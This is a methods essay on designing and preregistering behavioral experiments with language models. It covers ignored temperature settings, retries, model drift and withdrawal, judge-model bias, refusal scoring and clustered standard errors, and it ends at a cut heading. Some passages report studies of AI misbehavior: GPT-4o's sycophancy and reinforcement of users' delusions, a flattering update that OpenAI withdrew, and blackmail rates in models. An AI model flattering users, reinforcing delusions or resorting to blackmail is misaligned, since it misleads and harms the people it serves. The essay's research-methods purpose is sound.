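A gateway, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting the models, may drop the temperature setting without warning. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems through the gateway OpenRouter, with the temperature set to 0 on every call. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting, and a request sent directly to OpenAI that includes it fails with an error. Through OpenRouter, a request to GPT-5.5 with a temperature of 1.5 produced a normal answer, so the gateway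 had evidently removed the setting and the model had used its default. DeepSeek R1 accepts a temperature, but according to its documentation the value has no effect. Two identical requests to R1 at temperature 0 gave the same answer with different derivations.

Akimitsu describes all the calls in the main text as made at temperature zero, but explains in an appendix that the setting did not work on several of the reasoning models. This affects one of the findings. When a problem contained an irrelevant passage, models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer over five runs, while models that reason by default changed their answers more often. Akimitsu attributes this to reasoning, but temperature may also contribute, since the setting worked on many of the other models.

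Support for these settings varies by model. According to OpenRouter's documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top_p and top_k (the last two restrict sampling to the most probable tokens). OpenRouter also ignored its main reasoning effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, when it began passing the setting on. An unchanged script that set high effort may therefore have run under different conditions before and after that date.

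Whether OpenAI's models accept a temperature setting depends on the reasoning effort. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another forum thread, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when the effort is "none", its default. The thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reports that when a request leaves out the effort, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature but GPT-5.5 does not, because its default effort is different. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the effort "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If temperature still requires that option, researchers cannot set it on GPT-6 Astra.

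Turning reasoning off to gain control of the temperature can change the behavior under study, as it did for GPT-5.6-Luna on logic puzzles. It is also not always possible. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if thinking is turned off at an effort level above "high".

### What to record and register

When a model does not accept a temperature setting, the preregistration should say so instead of listing a value that has no effect. It can state, for example, that the request omits temperature, that reasoning effort is "high", and that each prompt will be sent a fixed number of times. The results then describe the model at its provider's default temperature, and the repeated runs show how much its behavior varies at that setting.

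If a researcher leaves a setting out, the provider's default applies, and the provider can change it. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists leaving the temperature or the reasoning effort unset among nine poor practices in software that calls language models. Researchers should set whatever settings the model accepts, for both the judge and the model under study. Before registering, they should send a test request directly to the provider, because a gateway may hide an error.

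The log should be detailed enough for researchers to spot later changes. For every call, Akimitsu recorded the model that served the request, the number of input, output and hidden reasoning tokens, the time taken, the cost and the reason the model stopped. The full request, the date and the company that hosted the model are also worth saving. On OpenRouter, one host of DeepSeek R1 cut replies off at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000, so the choice of host could determine whether the model reached an answer.

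### Temperature, seeds, retries and stopping as forking paths

A researcher can defend almost any temperature. A temperature of 0 makes runs more repeatable, 1 may be closer to what users get, and 0.7 is a common compromise. If a researcher tests a treatment that has no effect at four temperatures, with fresh outputs at each and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

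Seeds are easier to abuse because no seed is better than another, so a researcher can discard one run and start again without changing the methods section. Suppose the weaker of the two strategies that Potatmitis and colleagues compared wins 23% of paired runs. A researcher who prefers that strategy, and who repeats the comparison up to three times and reports its first win, will publish the wrong ranking 54% of the time.

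Retries can change a result even when the researcher has no preference about the outcome. Many scripts resend a request when the reply is empty or unusable, and a script may count a refusal as unusable. In the example with a one-logit lead, a single run at T = 1 gives compliance 27% of the time. Allowing one retry after a refusal raises this to 47%, and allowing two raises it to 61%. If the script retries more often in one condition than in another, the retries alone can create a difference between them.

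Dropping failed calls can also bias the result, because models reason longest on the hardest problems and so are most likely to hit the length limit there. When a reply hit the limit, Akimitsu retried it up to twice and marked it as missing, not wrong, if it still failed. Of 45,600 planned replies, 198 were missing, spread evenly across the conditions. A preregistration should specify which failures trigger a retry, how many retries are allowed and how the analysis treats calls that still fail.

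The preregistration should also specify when sampling stops. Adding outputs until a test is significant inflates false positives, as Simmons and colleagues showed. Some measures rise with more sampling even without a test, including the percentage of requests that are unstable, meaning that they produce both refusal and compliance across runs. A request that gets compliance 5% of the time has a 23% chance of producing both in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. This is one reason the last column of Larsen's results is the highest, and it means that percentages of unstable requests are comparable only between studies with the same number of runs.

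A budget can also end an experiment early. Akimitsu's script, for example, would have stopped at a fixed spending limit. Such a limit does not depend on which hypothesis the results favor, but if a script finishes one condition before starting the next, the later conditions will lose the most data. Sending the requests in random order prevents this.

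## Model versions that change or are withdrawn

A product name such as "GPT-5" or "Claude" does not fully identify what researchers tested in an experiment. The output depends on several layers behind that name, and most of them can change while the name stays the same.

| Layer | What it is | Can it change without notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training | Not in a copy the researcher holds |
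| Snapshot | A dated name for one set of weights, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | It should not, but the provider can withdraw it |
| Product name or alias | An undated name, such as gpt-5-chat-latest | Yes, the provider can point it at new weights |
| Hidden system prompt | Instructions that an app adds before the user's message | Yes |
| Serving software | The programs that run the weights on the provider's machines | Yes |
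| Third-party gateway | A forwarding service such as OpenRouter | Yes, including which model or host it uses |

An API response sometimes includes the dated name of the snapshot behind an alias. Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, in *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, requested "gpt-4" from OpenAI and logged the name in the response, gpt-4-0613. Other names they used, such as deepseek-chat, contain no date.

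An unofficial service that resells access to well-known models can return a false model name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 such services that researchers used in 187 academic papers. An audit of three of them found widespread differences from the official services, and evidence that some endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) served a different model from the one advertised.

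A model can also behave differently in an app than through the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user hold 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, signs of mania and similar themes. Human graders scored the strength of harmful behaviors, including sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions. GPT-4o averaged 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT, where it also suggested outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 scored slightly higher in ChatGPT (2.3) than through the API (2.0). OpenAI offers these API models for evaluating how ChatGPT behaves, but the app may add a system prompt, tools or safety filters that researchers cannot see.

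### The first well-known measurement of drift

Drift is a change over time in the behavior of a product whose name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly said whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
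| Answered sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as submitted | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed after removal of non-code text | 52.0% | 70.0% |

The last two rows describe the same programs. The code had improved in the June snapshot, but the testing site rejected it because the snapshot put formatting marks around it.

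The first version of the paper did not include the last row, and the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the paper had counted a change of format as a loss of ability. The essay also objected that the original math test used only prime numbers. On 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite", so the apparent loss of skill was mostly a change in what the model guessed.

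Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the March snapshot still scored 84%. The choice of composites may explain why this result disagrees with the essay's. The essay excluded composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which more than 80% are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that finds small factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would produce both results.

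According to the essay, the later training that companies regularly do can change a model's behavior a great deal while its capabilities stay largely the same. That stability in capabilities matters less for behavioral experiments, because they measure behavior. GPT-4's sudden reluctance to give opinions is a real change for a study of opinions, even if the model could still give them.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the version stays the same. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed. Two runs of the March snapshot differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June snapshot differed on 7.0%, so random variation explains only a small part of the change between versions.

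### Documented changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that users complained, and OpenAI reversed it after a week. A sycophancy experiment run on ChatGPT that week would have measured a version that OpenAI soon withdrew.

The behavior of gpt-5-chat-latest reversed between August and October that year. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October API results with the SpiralBench benchmark's August results from the same 14 opening prompts. Harmful behaviors outweighed helpful ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviors outweighed harmful ones by a similar order of magnitude in October. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a difference in test setup is a less likely explanation. OpenAI documents the name as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so it had never promised a fixed model.

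Faults in the systems that serve a model can change its behavior even when its dated version name stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's output. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two of the incidents. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and the other some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) adds that one of the issues also affected Opus 3.

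When users complained about Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file never changes, that every server runs the same software, and that he saw nowhere drift could occur. Willison also recorded this statement. The 2025 bugs show that a fixed model file does not guarantee stable behavior.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 to the company's coding agent, none of which affected the API:

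- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to keep replies short. It removed the instruction on April 20, after finding a 3% drop on one evaluation.

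A researcher who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with default settings throughout March and April could have collected data under five configurations: high and medium effort, each with and without the bug, and high effort with the length limit. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

Such changes distort results most when a researcher finishes one condition before starting the next. If the control replies date from March 3 and the treatment replies from March 5, the measured treatment effect includes the effect of lower reasoning effort. Random ordering spreads the change across both conditions and also protects the comparison if the experiment stops early. It does not help if the change alters the treatment effect itself.

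### Withdrawal and replication

When a provider withdraws a model, outside researchers can no longer collect data from it. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models a 21-question physics test, asking each question 30 times. They finished collecting data on January 10, 2026. Google retired gemini-3-pro-preview on March 9, less than four months after releasing it.

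Tufino and colleagues had used a temperature of 0.7 and wanted to check their results at Google's recommended setting of 1. Gemini 3 Flash was still available, so they could change its temperature alone. For the Pro model, they had to use its successor, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, with the thinking level at "medium" instead of the default "high". The model version, temperature and thinking level therefore all changed at once.

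The types of error stayed similar, which suggests that they did not depend much on any of the three. But Flash's lead over Pro, 97.0% to 88.6% in the main experiment, shrank. Because the Pro model had changed too, the check cannot rule out temperature as the cause of the gap, although Tufino and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that it was not.

The researchers plan to publish the raw outputs so others can check the scoring. But without the original model, nobody can generate new outputs to test whether a surprising result was a fluke. Testing a later model instead shows whether the finding generalizes.

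In Chen and colleagues' prime-number test, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 points in the March snapshot and made almost no difference in the June snapshot, which did not follow the instruction. For GPT-3.5, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in March and raised it by 15.8 in June. A researcher who found a large effect in GPT-4 in March and another who failed to find it in June could both be right. If the March snapshot were withdrawn, nobody could tell whether the model had changed or the first finding was a false positive.

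Rerunning an experiment on the same model snapshot is a better test of whether the original finding was true than running it on a later model. Results from later models are more useful for judging a claim about language models in general. A different result can also be informative, such as the lower blackmail rates found in newer models.

### Model choice as a forking path

Suppose a researcher tests a treatment on eight models, has no real effect on any of them, and reports only the two in which it seemed to work. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, and the tests are independent, at least two of the eight will give such a result about 1.6% of the time. If the researcher had named two models in advance, both would do so only 0.06% of the time. Readers would see an effect that "replicated" in a second model either way, but the selective researcher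 is about 25 times as likely to report one. Tests on different models are also rarely independent, because they often share the same questions, and an oddity in those questions can create the same false effect in several models.

Choosing which models to report can mislead readers even if every reported result is real. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models business statistics that were too weak to establish cause and effect, and measured how often the replies explained why. When the prompt asked for an academic analysis, 92–100% of replies did so, but only 7–18% did when it asked for management advice. In this study, though, reporting any one of the four models alone would have led to the same conclusion.

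The four models differed on one of the six advice prompts, which asked more openly how to judge the matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 explained the problem in all ten trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in four. Okumura reported all four models, but a researcher who left out Gemini could have concluded that an open question reliably prevents the failure.

Researchers can easily find a reason to leave out a model, such as that it is old, is only a preview or refuses too often. In a preregistration, they can list the snapshots, commit to reporting results for all of them and state what they will do if a provider withdraws one during the study. Registering an analysis for an unreleased model is a stronger safeguard, because the researchers cannot have tried the model already.

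### How to detect a changed model

| Record or test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model name requested and returned | An alias that now points to another snapshot | Serving faults and false names |
| Date and time of each call | Overlap with a fault the provider reports later | Changes that nobody reports |
| Stored outputs | Scoring errors and differences from later outputs | The cause of a difference |
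| Open weights with a hash | Any change to the model file | Changes in the software that runs it |
| Fixed test prompts | Changes in the behaviors they cover | Changes in other behaviors |
| Statistical test of two endpoints | Differences between their outputs | Small differences, and whether a difference matters |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Rover and colleagues' records, which include the prompt, the output and several hashes, averaged only about four kilobytes and added only 25 milliseconds per run. Open weights give the strongest protection against withdrawal because a researcher can keep a copy indefinitely, but keeping a copy is impossible for closed models and impractical for many large ones.

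Researchers can check any model for changes by sending it the same test prompts before, during and after the experiment and comparing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes testing this method on both unchanged and deliberately altered models. Two samples from an unchanged model should show no difference beyond chance, while altered models should show a difference, and the size of the alteration indicates how sensitive the prompts are. If the prompts detect no change during an experiment, the researcher should report how large a change the prompts could have missed. For example, if a model refuses 90% of 200 requests both times, the 95% confidence interval for the change is roughly ±6 percentage points, treating the replies as independent.

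Kaplan created drift by training two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B gave answers indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same trained models showed drift that grew steadily with the harmful share. A researcher who runs fixed prompts with only one reasoning setting can therefore miss a change. Looking only at an overall score can also hide one. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, two shifted clearly but the overall score did not move.

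A statistical test can compare whole outputs without first deciding which behavior to score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several outputs per prompt from a reference model P and an endpoint Q. For each pair of outputs to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Leaving out a scaling constant, the test statistic is

D = (average matches within P) + (average matches within Q) − 2 × (average matches between P and Q)

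Suppose P's two outputs are "I can't help" and "I can't assist", and Q's are "Sorry, not possible" and "Sorry, not allowed". Counting words as tokens, each pair matches in two positions, and no output from P matches one from Q in any position, so D = 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. If P and Q were the same, outputs would match as often between the samples as within them, and D would be close to zero. To get a p-value, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the outputs between the two samples and counts how often D is at least as large as the original value.

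With an average of ten outputs for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as watermarking or quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save computing power. It was much less able to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Researchers can also test a closed model by comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, if they saved enough outputs at the start.

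*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much less success. For quantized versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about what chance would produce at the usual threshold. Different serving software could also make two copies of the same model look different. That is a false alarm for someone checking whether a model was substituted, but it matters to a behavioral researcher if the difference also affects refusals or sycophancy.

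## Scoring rules, exclusions and the count of independent observations

Researchers must convert a model's text outputs into numbers before running a statistical test. Typically, a script searches each output for an answer or label, sets aside refusals and outputs it cannot parse, and may request replacements. A rule or a judge model then scores the rest. Each step can create or hide a difference between conditions, even if the researcher chose the prompts, settings and model well.

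A mismatch in a single character can distort a count of refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models prompts about people with mental health conditions, described as either American or North Korean. They searched the responses for phrases such as "I can't" to find refusals. In one of their two datasets, this search would have found 71 refusals, with 1.15 times as many for North Korean prompts as for American ones. But Llama 3.1 8B sometimes wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the search did not match. All 20 refusals missed for this reason were responses to North Korean prompts, so including them raised the count to 91 and the ratio to 1.76.

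### Dropping refusals

Suppose a researcher collects 100 outputs in each of two conditions.

| Condition | Harmful | Safe | Refused | Harm if refusals count as safe | Harm if refusals are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20% | 40% |

Dropping the refusals makes B look twice as harmful as A, although both produced 20 harmful outputs. Both conditions used the same 100 requests, but the treatment affects which outputs the researcher drops, so the comparison is no longer fair. B may only have made the model refuse 50 requests that it would otherwise have answered safely. That would raise the harmful rate by shrinking the total, without making any answer more harmful.

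The same counts could also hide a large effect. Suppose the 50 requests the model refused under B include all 20 that led to harm under A. Then the 50 requests it answered under B produced no harmful outputs under A and 20 under B, an increase of 40 percentage points. The researcher can tell these cases apart by checking how the model responded under A to the 50 requests it answered under B, preferably using several outputs per request.

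Counting refusals as safe avoids this bias if the question is how often a request leads to harm. But it hides that B refuses half of all requests, which is a serious fault if many of them are harmless. Reporting the harmful, safe and refused shares separately shows readers both the harm rate and the refusal rate.

Retrying refused requests can bring the bias back. Suppose all the outputs in B are replies to one prompt, and the script resends each refused request once. The 50 new replies will include about 10 more harmful ones, so the measured harm rate rises to 30%. If the script keeps resending until it gets an answer, the rate rises to 40%, the same as if the researcher had dropped the refusals. The final dataset will then contain 100 answers and no record of the refusals unless the script logs them.

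Kashif and colleagues show that including refusals can also mislead. In their other dataset, Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, while the other two models never refused. When the researchers scored only the answers, North Korean prompts got 2.16 times the American score on one list of biased words. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains few biased words. Llama's more frequent refusals for North Korean prompts therefore made the bias against that group look smaller. Another word list gave a higher ratio with refusals included, but only because it contained "can", which the software had split off from "can't". Judge models did no better, because they scored each output separately and so could not compare refusal rates between groups.

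Researchers can check whether a treatment changes how often a model refuses. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer, which raised their error rate on medical questions by an average of 8.6 percentage points. To test whether the training had weakened the models' safeguards, they also sent harmful requests to the original and warm versions, and both refused at similar rates. Similar refusal rates make bias from excluding refusals less likely but do not rule it out, because the two versions may refuse different requests.

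Refusals can also depend on settings unrelated to the hypothesis. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused two veterinary questions in 471–479 of 480 runs with thinking off or effort set to low, but never with a fixed thinking budget. The main analysis excluded both questions from every condition, which keeps the comparison fair but means the result doesn't cover them.

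*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals and unreadable replies, then repeats the analysis with each missing reply replaced by the most common answer to that question. This replacement assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the others. A stricter check is to recalculate the result under the two most extreme assumptions about the missing answers. In the example above, the rate of harmful answers in B would be 20% if all 50 refused requests had produced safe answers, and 70% if all had produced harmful ones.

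### How scoring errors become findings

A judge model can be accurate overall and still create a false effect if its errors are more common in one condition. Suppose 20% of outputs are harmful in both conditions, A and B, and the judge flags all of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the safe outputs in A and 15% of those in B, perhaps because B's outputs are longer. Measured harm is then 24% in A and 32% in B. The judge labels 92% of outputs correctly, but with 1,000 outputs per condition the false 8-point difference has a p-value below 0.001. Collecting more outputs would make the p-value smaller without removing the bias.

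Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 text-labeling tasks from 21 datasets. One task, for example, was to decide whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labeled the texts at temperature 0, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

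They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels, and checked whether the two results agreed on significance and direction. The table shows the results for the best and worst models, and for labels assigned at random.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
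|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference that human labels did not show | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Found a difference in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The first row covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two rows cover the others. The overall risk gives both groups equal weight, so it is half the sum of the three rows. By this measure, the smallest Llama model did barely better than random labels.

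A researcher who searched through combinations of model and prompt could reach almost any conclusion. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. But each task had at least 90 combinations, and with any method, 90 independent tests of nonexistent effects would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The error rates in the table are more worrying because they apply to a researcher who picks one prompt without searching.

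Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as correct and remove texts on which annotators disagreed. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and model labels give 0.06, they count that as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same. Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold, but their rate was still substantial far from it. GPT-4o is now old and a newer model would probably label more accurately, but accuracy alone does not remove the risk of a wrong conclusion. On one task, labels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 96% still had a 16% risk of leading to one.

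These were existing texts by people, not outputs from a model experiment, but a judge model does the same job in both cases. Simpler scoring rules can fail too. For example, a keyword classifier changed the findings of a preregistered safety study discussed later.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Researchers often check an LLM judge against a sample of human labels, report high agreement and then analyze the judge's scores as if people had assigned them. Arawjo (2026) shows how this can fail on real data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Six models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The averaged scores' agreement with human raters was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a level researchers usually call "substantial". The averaged scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores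 did not (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated the essays on one topic.

In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was high, at about 0.8 to 0.9. This is probably because noise in a judge's ratings masks its bias, so the same bias is more likely to be statistically significant when the judge is precise.

Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. In its simplest form,

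corrected mean = judge's mean over all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labeled outputs

In the earlier example, the judge's harm rate for B is 32%. If human labels show that this is 12 points too high, the corrected rate is 20%. Each condition needs its own correction, and the confidence interval must allow for the small number of human labels. When Arawjo applied the method to the essays, with 30 per topic labeled by humans, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

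The people labeling the sample should not know which condition each output came from. The researcher must not use those labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then make fewer errors on the labeled outputs than on the rest.

The judge's scores add less information than their number suggests. Arawjo estimates that, for each topic, the 30 human labels combined with the judge's scores for roughly 215 essays were worth about 47 human labels. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this general kind reduced false positives but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than uncorrected combinations of human and model labels did. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives at around 10%. *LLM judges on trial* (2025), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes another approach, a framework for assessing the judge's reliability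 and answering the main research question in a single analysis.

### Why 1,000 outputs are not 1,000 tests

A researcher can overstate the evidence by counting repeated runs of one prompt as independent observations, even if every run is scored correctly. More runs make the result for that prompt more precise, but they do not show how much the model's behavior varies across prompts.

The score of one output can be written as

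score = μ + a + e

where μ is the average over all prompts of this kind, a is the amount by which this prompt differs from that average, and e is the random variation between outputs to the same prompt. Averaging over P prompts with R outputs each divides the variance of a by P and the variance of e by PR, the total number of outputs. The variance of the overall mean is therefore

σ²_prompt/P + σ²_output/(PR)

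Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between prompts and 50 points between outputs. Fifty points is about right for a yes-or-no score when the two answers are equally common. The standard error, the square root of the variance, depends heavily on how the researcher divides 1,000 calls among prompts.

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
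| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

The naive calculation treats all 1,000 outputs as independent and gives a standard error of 50/√1,000 ≈ 1.6 points in every row. For one prompt, this is less than a sixth of the true standard error. Single outputs to 25 different prompts would estimate μ about as precisely as 1,000 outputs to one prompt. Even unlimited outputs to the one prompt would leave a standard error of 10 points.

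Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication and recommends choosing the unit of analysis before collecting data. A researcher with only one prompt cannot calculate the correct standard error, because a single prompt gives no information about how much prompts differ.

If every prompt appears in both the treatment and control conditions, differences in how harmful the prompts are to begin with cancel out, and the only variation between prompts that remains is in the treatment's effect. The variance of the estimated effect is then σ²_effect/P + 2σ²_output/(PR), where σ_effect is the standard deviation of the effect between prompts and R is the number of outputs per prompt in each condition. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same pairing when comparing two models. If the two models' scores on the same questions vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula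 gives a paired comparison half the variance of an unpaired one.

### When prompts and models are a sample

The naive standard error of 1.6 points is correct if the claim is only about the prompts tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the larger population.

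To make a general claim, a researcher should treat the prompts as a sample and include the variation between them in the standard error. Miller likewise treats benchmark questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. But researchers usually write or select their prompts, so the sample is rarely random. If all 50 prompts come from one person's idea of a harmful request, the standard error will not reflect the requests that person would never think of.

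Treating models as a sample is harder to justify. Generalizing to all language models adds a term to the variance, σ²_model/M, where M is the number of models tested. If a treatment's effect has a standard deviation of 8 points between models, testing four models leaves a standard error of at least 4 points, however many prompts the researcher uses. The formula also assumes independent draws, but models from the same company often behave alike, and next year's models will come from a different population. With only a few models, it is usually better to report each one separately and limit the conclusion to them.

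### Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models

Clustered standard errors allow for similarity between outputs in the same group, such as replies to the same prompt. Miller gives the formula

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

where SE is the naive standard error, n is the number of outputs, s̄ is their average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different outputs in the same cluster. If outputs in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

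Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one. On a math test that asks the same questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. When every prompt has the same number of outputs, a researcher can get nearly the same result as clustering by averaging the outputs for each prompt and analyzing those averages. In a paired experiment, the researcher analyzes one difference per prompt.

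Lin advises against the usual clustered standard errors when there are few clusters, and recommends bias-corrected methods or additional checks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, argues more broadly that standard error bars usually understate uncertainty badly with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a model passes 20 out of 20 tests, the usual formula √[s̄(1 − s̄)/n] gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single proportion in small samples, runs from 84% to 100%.

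A hierarchical model estimates the average and the variation at each level together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the AI Security Institute's framework for fitting such models. Its levels can include repeated runs, questions, subject areas and models. The institute also maintains software that applies the method to logs from Inspect, its evaluation tool.

The central idea is partial pooling, which pulls each prompt's estimate toward the overall average, especially when that prompt has few outputs. In the simplest version, the prompt's own average gets the weight

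w = σ²_prompt / (σ²_prompt + σ²_output/R)

and the overall average gets the rest. With the standard deviations used above and 20 outputs per prompt, w is 0.44. If one prompt shows 60% harm and the overall average is 40%, the model estimates about 49% for that prompt. With 100 outputs, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 56%. This makes it less likely that a researcher will mistake a lucky run for an unusually dangerous prompt. HiBayES applies the same idea to yes-or-no scores through logistic regression.

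Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated its accuracy at 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. A simple average gives every question equal weight, so it comes to about 78% because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two areas because it weights them equally. Both figures are valid, so researchers should choose between them before seeing the results.

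Bayesian hierarchical models also require a prior, a statement made before seeing the data of which values are plausible. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that this adds researcher degrees of freedom, but argue that it at least makes the assumptions visible. The prior matters most when there are few groups. For example, two subject areas provide very little information about how much subject areas vary in general, so the prior largely determines the estimate of that variation.

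Under one of the study's rules for reading the results, two models count as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky because a model tested on only a few questions has a wide interval, which can easily contain another model's even if the two perform quite differently. A safer method is to estimate the difference between the models directly and check whether every value in its interval is too small to matter.

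### Choosing the number of prompts and outputs

For a fixed number of calls, the variance formula always favors more prompts with one output each. But good prompts take time to write and check, while repeated outputs are cheap. The most efficient number of outputs per prompt is

R = √[(cost of a prompt / cost of an output) × (σ²_output / σ²_prompt)]

With the standard deviations used above, the second ratio is 25. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as 16 outputs, the best choice is √(16 × 25) = 20 outputs per prompt. Some repetition is also necessary to measure how consistent the model is on each prompt.

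The researcher also needs to choose the smallest effect worth detecting when planning an experiment. Suppose this is 5 points, with an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. The standard error must then be at most about 5/2.8 ≈ 1.8 points. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each prompt gets 20 outputs per condition, the paired formula gives 84 prompts and 3,360 calls. With only four prompts, the standard error could not fall below 2 points, which is too large, however many calls were made. Detecting interactions usually requires even larger samples.

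The standard deviations for such a calculation can come from a pilot study or earlier work with similar prompts. These estimates are uncertain, so the researcher should repeat the calculation with larger values before fixing the sample size.

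## What preregistration does and how it has worked in psychology

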